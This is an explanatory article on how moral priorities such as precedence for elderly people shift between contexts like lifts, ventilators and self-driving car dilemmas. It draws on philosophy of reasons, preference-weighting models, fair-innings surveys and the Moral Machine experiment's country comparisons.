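# How ethical preferences vary with context, and how to measure priorities such as precedence for elderly people

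## What it means for an ethical preference to depend on context

An ethical preference is a person's view of which option or claim should morally come first. It is distinct from self-interest. A tired commuter may want to keep a seat on the bus and still think that the old man standing in the aisle should have it. People draw on such views when they give way in a queue, judge how a hospital should share out scarce treatment, or set up a machine that serves several users. A consideration that decides the question in one setting may matter little in another, or may support the opposite choice.

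People treat old age, for example, as a reason to put someone first in some decisions and last in others. By custom in many countries, younger bus passengers give up their seats to older ones. A traveller at a busy airport lift may also want an elderly person to go first, an example Reichert, Memon and colleagues use to introduce *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026). Many governments offered COVID-19 vaccines to the oldest people first. But Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues found in *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020) that most people in Britain would give the last ventilator to the younger of two patients who need it. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online study of whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, priority for the young was the third strongest preference, according to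 *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*.

One person could give all five answers without contradiction and have different reasons for each. To tell those reasons apart, we need a few definitions and some notation.

### Context, user status and precedence

In *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), the computer scientist Anind Dey defined context as any information that helps describe the situation of an entity, meaning any person, place or object that matters to the interaction between a user and an application. Engineers still build on this definition. Dey's example is an electronic guide for indoor tours. The weather is not context because it makes no difference to an indoor tour, but the presence of the user's travelling companions is, because it may affect which sites are of interest. *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*,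 by Dey and Abowd, identifies location, identity, time and activity as the primary types of context because each leads to further information. For instance, a system can use a person's identity to look up their birth date.

Dey's definition of context covers the user as well as the surroundings, which makes it too broad for the present question. If a person's age is part of the context, then anyone who ever treats old and young people differently has preferences that "depend on context", and the phrase is uninformative. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) starts from Dey's definition but divides it into environmental factors, such as location and time, and user status. User status covers a person's current physical, social or emotional conditions, such as being elderly, injured or anxious in crowds. Reichert and colleagues reserve the word "context" for the external factors.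 This section follows that narrower usage. Context means the circumstances of a decision outside the claimants themselves, including what is being allocated, and user status means the conditions of a claimant.

The line between context and user status is not perfectly sharp. A flight's departure time is context, while being about to miss that flight is user status, so a change in the departure time can alter a passenger's status. But separating the two makes it possible to test whether a preference depends on context, by checking whether the order of priority between two claimants changes when they move from a lift to an intensive care unit and their conditions stay the same.

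Contextual precedence is the priority that one kind of claimant gets over another in a given context. It depends on who the other claimant is, so an elderly person may come before a healthy young adult at the lift but after someone with a broken leg. A person may also hold that two claims are equal, so that neither has precedence and a coin toss should decide between them.

A number that expresses how much a consideration counts can be a weight or a rank, and the two are easy to confuse. Differences between weights have meaning, so going from 2 to 4 is the same step as going from 4 to 6, whereas ranks give only order. Weights can safely be added, but the result of adding ranks can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, Reichert and colleagues have users grade considerations from 1 to 5, and one of their imaginary users gives 4 to people with a small child, 3 to people in urgency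 and 2 to elderly people. With these grades, an elderly person in a hurry totals 5 and goes ahead of a parent with a small child, who has 4. If the grades are only ranks, 4, 2 and 1 would express the same order, but the elderly person would then total 3 and the parent would go first.

### A score for each claimant

With weights in hand, a simple model of precedence gives every claimant a score:

S(i, c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · xₖ(i, c)

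Here i is the claimant, c is the context, and k runs over the attributes that matter to the person judging, such as difficulty in standing, urgency, or chance of survival. The term xₖ(i, c) is how far attribute k applies to claimant i in context c, and wₖ(c) is the weight that person gives it in that context. Claimant A takes precedence over claimant B when S(A, c) is greater than S(B, c). The model simplifies by assuming that considerations add up and do not modify one another, but researchers use it widely. For example, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) use a weighted sum of this form in *Moral Change or Noise?* to model choices between kidney patients.

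What a researcher or a machine observes is not the score, though. It is an answer, and answers also respond to things that have no bearing on the merits. So the model needs one more term. The person answers "A" when

S(A, c) − S(B, c) + e > 0,

where e stands for the effect of wording, the order of the options, tiredness, inattention and chance. An apparent change in precedence can then come from x, from w or from e: from the facts, from the weights, or from the answering.

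### When the facts change

*Example: old age signals a higher risk of death from COVID-19, but no such risk for a passenger who has to stand on a bus.*

A person's priorities between two claimants can reverse from one context to another even if the person's values stay the same. Suppose someone cares only about how much being served first raises a claimant's chance of survival, and gives that gain the same weight in every context. In this invented example, early vaccination raises an 80-year-old's chance of surviving the winter by 5 percentage points and a 30-year-old's by 0.1, so the 80-year-old goes first. In intensive care, a ventilator raises the 80-year-old's chance of survival by 20 points and the 30-year-old's by 60, so the 30-year-old goes first.

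Anyone who records only "old" and "young" will miss this. The apparent weight of old age in a set of choices is really a compound:

apparent weight of age = weight of age itself + Σₘ (weight of m × how strongly age signals m)

where m runs over all the attributes that go along with age and that the data leave out. The apparent weight can swing from positive to negative between two contexts simply because age signals something different in each.

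A judgment depends on the facts as the judge believes them, and those beliefs may be wrong. Economists face this problem when they study discrimination. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that a continuum of combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same unequal treatment. In terms of the score, a gap of 12 points between two claimants could come from a weight of 3 and a believed difference of 4, or from a weight of 6 and a believed difference of 2. In the paper's hiring experiment, employers offered American workers less than Indian workers who had performed equally well. The researchers asked employers what performance they expected, and found that mistaken beliefs accounted for most of the gap. With data on performance alone, the gap would have looked like a dislike of Americans.

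### When the weight changes

*Example: someone holds that frailty should decide who takes the lift first, and that years not yet lived should decide who gets the ventilator.*

This person may know every relevant fact in both places, but how much each fact counts differs, so the weight wₖ(c) has one value for the lift and another for the ventilator. The ethical preference itself depends on context only when these weights change with context.

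To separate a preference for younger patients from beliefs about who would benefit more, a researcher has to hold the facts constant. In part of their ventilator survey, Wilkinson and colleagues stated that both patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, and 71 to 79 per cent of respondents still chose the younger patient unless the two were almost the same age. The share rose when age lowered the chance of survival. If respondents believed the stated facts, expected benefit explains only part of the preference for the young in that setting.

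Writers disagree about what age stands in for when it affects a preference. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, separates two justifications for using age. The first is efficiency. Treating a younger patient tends to produce more benefit, so age is a proxy for the expected benefit. The second is equity. Older people have already had more life, or enough of it, so fairness favours the young. Davies argues that the equity justification also depends on a factual claim, that the old have had better lifetimes than the young, and that this claim often fails among adults. Some people of 34 have already had more welfare and opportunity than some people of 70. If Davies is right, part of the apparent weight on age is a weight on how much someone has already had from life, combined with a doubtful belief about who has had more.

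So whether a shift counts as a change in facts or in weights depends partly on which attributes the model lists. Dietrich and List (2016) make this point more generally in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. In their theory, people choose between bundles of properties, and context can change which properties a person cares about. For example, some surroundings make a shopper diet-conscious, which in the notation above means that a weight rises from zero. Context can also be one of the things the person cares about. A dinner guest may always take the second-largest slice of cake because taking the largest would be impolite, and which slice is impolite to take depends on what else is on the plate.

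We can describe a passenger who gives up a seat to an old person as having either a weight on old age that is high on buses and low elsewhere, or a constant weight on "being old in a place where custom reserves seats for the old". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. A workable convention is to let x describe the claimant and what the good would do for them, and to let everything else about the setting, including customs, act through w.

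### When only the answer changes

*Example: a respondent picks the younger patient on Monday and the older one on Thursday, in reply to the same question.*

Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, it averaged between 6 and 20 per cent depending on the question. A researcher who asks about each context only once could mistake that much instability for a modest effect of context. Differences in question format can also look like an effect of context. In a German survey, *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, abstract questions let people put the elderly before everyone else and also put children before everyone else, which is impossible for someone who must choose between described patients.

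Changes of this sort are harder to isolate than they seem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a goal and a method, good or bad, of turning that goal into action. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some method would produce that behaviour from that goal. For example, a doctor who always picks the younger patient may value young lives and choose competently, or may value old lives and get every decision backwards. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the account with both the goal and the method reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. To rule it out, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

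In practice the assumptions can be mild. Nearly everyone would grant that a person's weights don't change within half an hour, so if the same question gets two answers in one sitting, the difference belongs to e. That assumption is much less safe over a year. Wording also calls for a judgement. Dietrich and List suggest that a new description can change which properties a person attends to, which would make its effect a change of weight. The reason for assigning that effect to e instead is that a description with no new information gives nobody a reason to change the order of two claimants.

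### Why a decision system has to tell them apart

The distinction matters a great deal for a system that has to learn from past answers and apply them to new cases, because each source of variation needs a different remedy. It hardly matters for a person deciding what to do at a lift door.

When priorities differ because the facts differ, the solution is more accurate information. If a disease mainly kills young adults, a vaccination system that has learned to put those at greatest risk first will switch to them as soon as it has the new mortality figures, while one that has learned "old people first" as a value will still put old people first. Any mistaken beliefs held by the people whose answers train the system also need to be corrected. Bohren and colleagues recommend asking people directly what they believe, or giving them accurate information and seeing whether their choices change.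 The employers in their study did adjust their wage offers after learning how each group had actually performed.

When the weight differs between contexts, more facts will not help, and the system needs a separate weight for each context. If someone gives old age a weight of +3 when deciding who uses a lift first and −3 when deciding who gets a ventilator, averaging the two gives zero, which is wrong in both cases.

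Noise and wording effects call for better measurement, such as repeating questions, varying their wording, and offering an option to treat the claimants equally. If a system stores these effects as weights, its decisions will depend on irrelevant factors such as how tired a respondent was. But a changed answer may also reflect real reconsideration, which a designer would discard by smoothing out every change.

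Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that ethical preferences vary between people and with context, so a system must elicit and revise them while it runs, within legal and safety limits. Memon and colleagues call quantifying such preferences a key challenge. Their robots for airports and hospitals store a user's grade for "give precedence to elderly people" separately for each setting, which corresponds to wₖ(c). In their example, Bob, who is elderly, goes ahead of Alice, who has an injured leg, at the airport lift but gives way to her in a hospital corridor. The example mixes two sources of variation. Bob's grades differ between the two places, and so do the facts, because he is about to miss a flight only at the airport.

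## Why the same consideration counts differently from one situation to another

Suppose someone thinks old age is a reason to give a person first place at the lift but last place in intensive care. Either old age itself carries different moral weight in the two situations, or it is a sign of other things, such as difficulty in waiting, whose weight never changes. Philosophers have argued since about 1930 over which explanation is right for reasons in general.

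### Ross: reasons that keep their force but can lose

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that some types of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, are always obligatory in a sense. He called these obligations prima facie duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, such a duty can conflict with another that is more important in the circumstances. What a person ought to do overall therefore varies from case to case, even though the duties stay the same. Ross did not think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what a person ought to do overall.

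Suppose that helping people who struggle to stand or wait is a prima facie duty in Ross's sense, and that it has a weight of 3 in every situation. At the lift nothing else is at stake, so the frail old man goes first. In intensive care his frailty still counts for 3, but the other patient's better chance of survival counts for 8, so the other patient takes priority. The order of priority reverses even though no weight has changed. The duty to the old man remains, so a doctor who gives the ventilator to someone else still has a reason to do whatever else she can for him.

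### Dancy: reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. He calls this view holism, and he calls the opposing view, that a reason must always favour the same side, atomism. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may not count even slightly in its favour. Ross would say that the humour still counts in its favour but the offence counts for more.

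Berker (2013), in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, separates two arguments that Dancy has given for holism. The earlier one relies on examples. Borrowing a book from Ben normally gives Ann a reason to return it to him, but not if Ben stole it from a library. So the same fact is a reason in one case but not in another, and atomism is false. In other examples, a consideration that usually favors an act counts against it. The pleasure an act would bring is usually a reason to do it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, Dancy thinks his pleasure counts against squashing them.

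The later argument is more general:

1. Reasons for belief are holistic. An object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but it is a reason to think the opposite for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue.
2. Everyday practical reasons, the ones with no moral content, are holistic.
3. Aesthetic reasons are holistic. A metaphor that improves one poem may be trite in another.
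4. It would be very strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all the others.

Therefore moral reasons are holistic too.

Berker doubts the first premise. Many who study knowledge would say that how things look is never the basic reason for a belief. The drug example may also be unrepresentative, since it is much harder to think of anything that would reverse someone's reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3.

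Dancy's terms for the surrounding facts are useful even to people who reject his conclusion. An enabler allows another fact to be a reason, and a disabler prevents it from being one. An intensifier makes a reason stronger, and an attenuator makes it weaker. On a bus, a local custom of giving seats to the old might enable a passenger's old age to count as a reason to offer a seat. If an old passenger arrives in a wheelchair, they already have a seat, which disables the usual reason to offer one.

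According to holism, any consideration could count for an act in one case and against it in another, but some may happen to count the same way in every real case. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses weak particularism, the more cautious view that some considerations change in this way and others never do. Its supporters cannot defend it by saying that all reasons are holistic, so they have to argue for each consideration separately. Old age seems to be a consideration that changes, while the fact that an act would make an animal suffer more plausibly never does.

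### The reply that the reason was badly described

Atomists have an obvious answer to the stolen book example. They can say that Ann's full reason was that she had borrowed from Ben a book that rightfully belonged to him, which is always a reason to return it. Several philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, have defended versions of this reply, which treats what Dancy calls reasons and enablers as parts of one larger reason.

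Applied to age, the reply is that "old" in the bus example was shorthand for a more exact reason, which is that the passenger was frail and might fall. That reason never counts against giving him the seat. It also doesn't depend on age, so a frail 30-year-old has just as strong a claim to the seat, while a fit 70-year-old has no such claim.

Replacing "old" with "frail" may not be enough, though, because frailty can also count differently from one situation to another. It favours a passenger who needs a seat, but it can count against a patient who needs a ventilator, because frail patients are less likely to survive intensive care. An atomist therefore has to use more specific descriptions, such as "would suffer more from standing" for the passenger and "would gain less from treatment" for the patient. Each of these does seem to count the same way across situations.

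Dancy objects that each enabler can have enablers of its own, so the full reason could grow until it includes nearly every fact about the situation, and a principle that long would be useless to anyone deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a related worry, that a reason made of so many facts would rarely occur twice. Berker replies that in Dancy's own examples it is hard to find more than three or four facts to add. Dancy can still say that nothing guarantees a stopping point, but this shows only that reasons need not be constant, not that any particular reason varies.

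For age, the list of facts to add seems short enough to write down. Even a holist can accept written principles if the enablers and disablers follow a pattern. Kant, for example, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits the way of achieving it, so a fixed rule determines when happiness counts. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents", but principles that held reliably by accident would still be good enough for predicting what people will choose.

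### Kagan: why add?

Ross and Dancy disagree about what a single consideration does. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) examined how considerations combine, and criticized a common method of argument that James Rachels had used in 1975. In one of Rachels's cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

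The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Kagan's objection to Rachels's argument, which draws a conclusion about all cases from one pair. Rachels needs the premise that a factor with any moral relevance makes a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. This premise assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan points out that in another pair, also differing only in killing and letting die, the killing seems far worse, so if the method is sound, the two pairs prove contradictory conclusions. He also objects that nobody has explained why the contributions should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way.

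Suppose a hospital scored each patient's priority for a ventilator as the number of years they are short of a full life, multiplied by the number of years treatment would add. One patient is 50 years short and another is 10 years short. If treatment would add a week (about 0.02 years) to either life, their scores are 1 and 0.2, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. If it would add 20 years, the scores are 1,000 and 200. A researcher who asked only about the extra week could conclude that age is irrelevant, although it matters a great deal under the same rule when treatment adds 20 years.

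No set of fixed weights can reproduce some patterns of judgment. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses an example from John Horty in which heat and rain are each reasons not to go running, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. In the extreme version, a person should run if it is both hot and wet or neither, and otherwise stay at home. Suppose heat has weight w₁ and rain has weight w₂, each factor scores +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the person should run when the weighted total is at least zero. Staying at home on a hot, dry day requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and staying at home on a cool, wet day requires −w₁ + w₂ < 0. Adding the two gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

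A defender of addition can reply that heat and rain matter only because of the discomfort they cause, which can still go into a sum. Keeling thinks this reply works here but not against a simpler problem, in which one service is for anyone who is elderly or injured and another is only for people who are both. With the same scoring and a weight of 1 on each factor, someone who is both totals 2, someone who is only one totals 0, and someone who is neither totals −2. A total of 0 must qualify for the first service but not for the second, so no single threshold fits both. An engineer could set a different threshold for each service, but Keeling wants a general account of what people ought to do and argues that no plausible repair saves the additive model.

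How much this matters is disputed. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) uses the example of a view he attributes to Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Happiness has no fixed value on that view, but if we divide the situation into different parts, including conditional ones such as "happy if virtuous", the values of the parts again add up to the value of the whole. Brown concludes that for facts, as opposed to physical objects, additivity puts almost no limit on which overall situations a person may prefer.

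Statisticians do something similar when they include an interaction, a term for cases in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Let x be 1 for an old claimant and 0 for a young one, and let c be 1 in intensive care and 0 at the lift. The old claimant's lead over the young one is then

a + b · c

With a = 3 and b = −6, old age is worth +3 at the lift and −3 in intensive care. Ross, Dancy and Kagan could all accept this formula as a description of someone's choices, but they would disagree about whether b reflects a real change in how old age counts or only shows that "old" was the wrong thing to measure.

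### What old age can stand for

Old age can stand for at least six considerations. An old person may be frail and find it hard to stand or wait. They may be more likely to die if they are not served. They usually have fewer years left to gain, and they have already lived more years. Some people hold that elders deserve respect for their age alone. Age also affects how likely a person is to have dependants, such as young children.

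The fair innings argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket, is based on some people having lived more years than others. In 1985 the philosopher John Harris proposed that everyone should have a chance to reach an appropriate length of life. The health economist Alan Williams took up the argument in 1997 and wrote of a feeling that everyone is entitled to a "normal" span of health. According to *Fair Innings* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2025), Williams's version concerns outcomes, covers whole lifetimes, includes an aversion to inequality, and can be put into numbers.

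Adler and colleagues put it into numbers with a prioritarian rule, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If a treatment adds Δ years to a life that would otherwise end at age t, its social value is

g(t + Δ) − g(t)

where g rises more and more slowly as lives get longer. Take g to be the square root, and let the treatment add 20 years for either a 40-year-old or a 60-year-old. Treating the younger patient is worth √60 − √40 = 1.42, and treating the older one √80 − √60 = 1.20, so the younger patient comes first although both gain the same amount. The two would tie if the younger patient gained only 16.6 years. The difference of 3.4 years is what Adler and colleagues call the age premium. It grows as g becomes more curved, and a rule that simply maximised years of life would have a premium of zero.

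Other versions of fair innings can lead to different choices between patients. Davies distinguishes equality between lifetimes, priority for the worse off, and sufficiency, under which a person's claim weakens once they have lived long enough. If 70 years is enough, age gives no reason to choose a patient of 72 over one of 85, whereas the square-root rule would still put the younger patient first. Davies also warns that surveys often compare a child with a pensioner, which can't show whether people want to put the young first or the old last. He cites a survey by Lewis and Charny in which 94 per cent preferred a patient of 5 to one of 70, and 80 per cent preferred a patient of 35 to one of 60. Between children of 2 and 8, 21 per cent chose the older child and 54 per cent gave no answer.

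The table shows which claimant each consideration tends to favour in five decisions. The entries are based on argument rather than measurement, and a dash means the consideration has little bearing on the decision.

| What old age stands for | Bus seat | Airport lift | Vaccine | Last ventilator | Unavoidable crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty and need | older | older | – | younger | – |
| Risk of death if not served | – | – | older | – | – |
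| Years left to gain | – | – | younger | younger | younger |
| Years already lived | – | – | younger | younger | younger |
| Respect for elders | older | older | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Dependants | – | – | varies | varies | varies |

A bus seat doesn't affect how long anyone lives, so the considerations that favour the young don't apply to it. When two patients need the same ventilator, both will die without it, so the risk of death doesn't favour either of them. Frailty is a reason to give someone the seat, but it counts against giving them the ventilator because it lowers the chance that treatment will work. Having dependants can be a reason to favour either the younger or the older person. A 40-year-old is more likely than a 75-year-old to have children at home, but a 20-year-old may have none while the 75-year-old looks after a disabled spouse.

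Vaccines are the one case where strong considerations conflict, and arithmetic can resolve the conflict. In the invented example of the 80-year-old and the 30-year-old, the vaccine raises the older person's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and the younger person's by 0.1. The ventilator raises the older person's chance by 20 points and the younger person's by 60. If the older person would live another 8 years after surviving and the younger another 50, the vaccine adds 0.4 expected years of life for the older person and 0.05 for the younger, while the ventilator adds 1.6 for the older and 30 for the younger. Someone whose only principle is to save as many years of life as possible would therefore vaccinate the older person first and give the ventilator to the younger.

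### How many people accept fair innings

Adler and colleagues surveyed 2,011 adults in France in January 2022 to find out whether people favour the young even when everyone would gain the same number of years. Respondents read about two patients who needed the same life-saving treatment and differed only in age. Both had lived pleasant lives and would stay in good health if treated. Respondents could choose the younger patient, choose the older one, or say they had no preference.

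When both patients would gain the same number of years, about half of respondents chose the younger, a third had no preference and a fifth chose the older. The share choosing the younger patient varied with the patients' ages, from 41 per cent for 40 and 60 to 47 per cent for 20 and 60 and 56 per cent for 60 and 80. Adler and colleagues suggest that some respondents thought an 80-year-old had already lived a full life. Others may have doubted that the years from 80 to 100 would be as good as they were asked to assume. If so, their answers partly reflect expected benefit.

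To measure how strongly people held these views, the researchers kept the patients' ages at 40 and 60, fixed the older patient's gain at 20 extra years, and varied the younger patient's gain.

| Years gained by the 40-year-old | Chose the younger (%) | No preference (%) | Chose the older (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49.7 | 35.4 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 33.0 | 43.9 |
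| 1 | 17.5 | 28.8 | 53.6 |

More than a sixth of respondents would give the younger patient one more year rather than give the older patient 20, which implies an age premium of over 19 years. The "no preference" answers in the middle column are harder to explain with weights. When the 40-year-old would gain 40 years, treating that patient means the two live to 80 and 60, while treating the 60-year-old means they live to 40 and 80. Treating the younger patient therefore gives more total years and a more equal outcome, yet over a third of respondents had no preference. If they had been balancing benefit against fairness, many should have started to prefer one patient as the younger patient's gain fell from 40 years to 1, but few did.

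These people may have answered "no preference" because they hold a rule of equal treatment that stops age and benefit from counting at all, much like one of Dancy's disablers. Adler and colleagues similarly suggest a principle of refusing to discriminate when lives are at stake, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. People could also have answered "no preference" because they were unsure or disliked being asked.

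Only about two thirds of respondents answered these five questions in line with a recognisable principle. Of these, 40 per cent followed fair innings, 31 per cent had no preference on any question, and 17 per cent consistently favoured the older patient, except in some cases when the younger would gain far more. Another 3 per cent always chose whoever would gain more years. So about a quarter of the whole sample consistently supported fair innings, far fewer than the answers to any single question with equal gains suggest.

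### Roles, queues and relationships

A person can also give different answers in different settings without comparing these reasons, because each setting brings certain rules to mind. At a lift or a ticket counter, people usually expect to go in order of arrival, and giving way to an elderly person is an exception. A bus with reserved seats displays that exception on a sign. In an emergency department, patients expect staff to treat the most urgent case first, regardless of who arrived earlier.

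"First come, first served" ranks people only by time of arrival, ignoring age, need and benefit. Some people want it even for life-saving treatment. Adler and colleagues cite research from several countries in which respondents often preferred order of arrival or a random draw to selecting among COVID-19 patients. These respondents may care about need but still think nobody should choose between patients on that basis.

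The chooser's role may also matter. A doctor, a lift attendant and a fellow passenger have different duties towards the same old man. The introduction to the French questionnaire asked respondents for their opinions as citizens and mentioned decisions that health authorities had to make when ventilators ran short. The researchers also recruited 114 health-care workers in case their experience gave them a different view. Adding them barely changed the results, but they would have made up only about 5 per cent of the combined sample, so even a large difference in their views could have gone unnoticed.

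Ross counts gratitude as a duty, so on his account a person's relationship to the claimant is a reason. A woman waiting for a lift with her father may owe him something she doesn't owe the other old man in the queue. She can consistently think that she should put her father first and that the lift attendant should not. Surveys about two patients who differ only in age deliberately leave out such relationships. They measure what people want from an impartial decision-maker, which may be a poor guide to what they would do, or think right, when they know the claimant.

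### The chooser's own stake

Self-interest can also affect who people think should come first. In the French survey, respondents over 34 were less likely than younger adults to follow fair innings, with odds of about 0.4 to 0.5 relative to having no preference. Self-interest could explain this, since fair innings favours the young. However, those aged 35 to 64 were also less likely to favour the older patient consistently, and the oldest respondents supported priority for the young more than some younger groups did. Age seems to have affected whether people chose at all as much as which side they chose.

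An experiment can test the influence of self-interest more directly by hiding what the chooser stands to gain. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) did this in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, using the choice between a younger and an older patient who need the same ventilator. They asked participants which policy they would want if they did not know which patient they were, a way of choosing rules that the philosopher John Rawls made famous as the veil of ignorance. According to the journalist Olga Khazan, the prompt described one option as a 50 per cent chance of being a 65-year-old who lives another 15 years and a 50 per cent chance of dying at 25.

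Huang and colleagues ran the study online with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276, preregistering both. In both, reasoning behind the veil of ignorance moved preferences towards saving the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants, who supported favouring the young when reasoning behind the veil but otherwise opposed it. The researchers conclude that this reasoning eliminated a self-serving bias.

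The details in the prompt are enough to give participants strong reasons to favour the younger patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the older patient dies at 80 and the younger at 25. If the younger patient gets it and gains y years, they die at 65 and 25 + y. Choosing the younger patient gives a longer average life whenever y is greater than 15, and neither patient dies as early as 25. A participant could therefore make that choice to maximise years of life or to avoid an early death, so we can't tell from the result which of these two reasons for favouring the young motivated it.

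In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) attribute the exercise's effect to impartial thinking. In earlier experiments on other dilemmas, including a medical one and a real choice between charities, they found that neither probabilistic reasoning nor simply taking other people's perspectives explained the effect.

But impartial people can disagree about age. Someone who thinks the patient who arrived first has the better claim cannot express that view through a gamble over ages at death. The older participants may have dropped a bias, or they may have set aside a sincere belief that patients should be treated equally or in order of arrival. Asking people to choose between policies without knowing their age or place in the queue would help to distinguish these explanations.

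## How priorities differ between countries and cultures

Most of the surveys described so far covered a single country, such as Britain, Germany or France. People elsewhere may weigh age differently, especially where custom demands more respect for elders. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) presents the largest comparison of countries, based on the online experiment about self-driving cars.

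### How the Moral Machine worked

The website opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Each visitor saw a drawing of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred, with no option to treat the groups equally. The 20 possible characters included a boy, an elderly woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

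Awad and colleagues wanted to measure nine factors at once. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These factors combine into about 26 million dilemmas, so the website drew a small sample for each visitor. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one entirely random. The other three factors varied at random throughout. An old man was as likely as a child to be crossing on a red light, so disapproval of jaywalking could not be mistaken for a preference for the young.

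The dilemmas about age set a younger character against an older one of the same sex: a child against an adult, an adult against an elderly person, or a child against an elderly person. "Sparing the young" therefore combines a preference for children with a preference against the old, and both seem to be present. When characters appeared alone in the random dilemmas, visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an ordinary adult. They spared elderly people less often than ordinary adults, and spared only the criminal, the dog and the cat even less often.

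Overall, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so visitors must have saved the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Older and younger respondents both favoured the young, for example, but to different degrees. The "older" respondents were the oldest quarter of a sample made up mostly of people in their twenties and thirties, so many may have been middle-aged.

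### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues located each visitor by their internet connection and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They scored each country on all nine preferences. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar countries or groups of countries, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan as well as mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France and some former French territories.

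The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues report these differences as z-scores rather than percentages:

z = (country's score − average score of all countries) / standard deviation

A negative z-score means that a country's preference for the young is weaker than average, not that people there prefer the old. Suppose the average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A country that scores 0.4 then has a z-score of −2, but its respondents still spared the younger group in 70 per cent of dilemmas. The real numbers are similar. In the paper's charts, countries range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that respondents spared the younger group in about 70 to 80 per cent of dilemmas.

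Some journalists nevertheless misreported the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for saving the young as a preference for saving the old. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, people in the Eastern cluster "were more likely to prefer saving older people over saving the young". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* makes the same mistake, describing Chinese and Japanese respondents as likely to spare the old.

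The likely cause is a confusion between rank and direction. Quartz lists China 115th, South Korea 110th and Japan 103rd out of 117 countries for sparing the young, while Canada comes 29th and Britain 34th. A low rank shows only that the preference is stronger in other countries. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, point out that all 117 favour the young on balance. Awad himself explained in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that people broadly shared the main preferences but that the degree of agreement varied.

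### Does culture explain the differences?

Awad and colleagues compared the country scores with an index of individualism by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Across 87 countries, people in more individualistic countries tended to have a stronger preference for sparing the young. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both lists have the same order. Awad and colleagues connect this result with the respect that collectivist cultures show to older people.

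Respect for elders can't be the whole explanation, because people in more collectivist countries were also less inclined to save the larger group, and respecting elders is no reason to care less about numbers. Across countries, the preference for saving the young and the preference for saving more lives had a correlation of 0.65. Perhaps more respondents in collectivist countries followed a rule that ignores both age and number, such as sparing whoever crosses legally. China fits this idea, since Quartz lists it 9th for sparing law-abiding pedestrians. Careless answers would also weaken every preference, because random clicking pulls all the scores towards zero, but carelessness alone would not put China near the top of any list.

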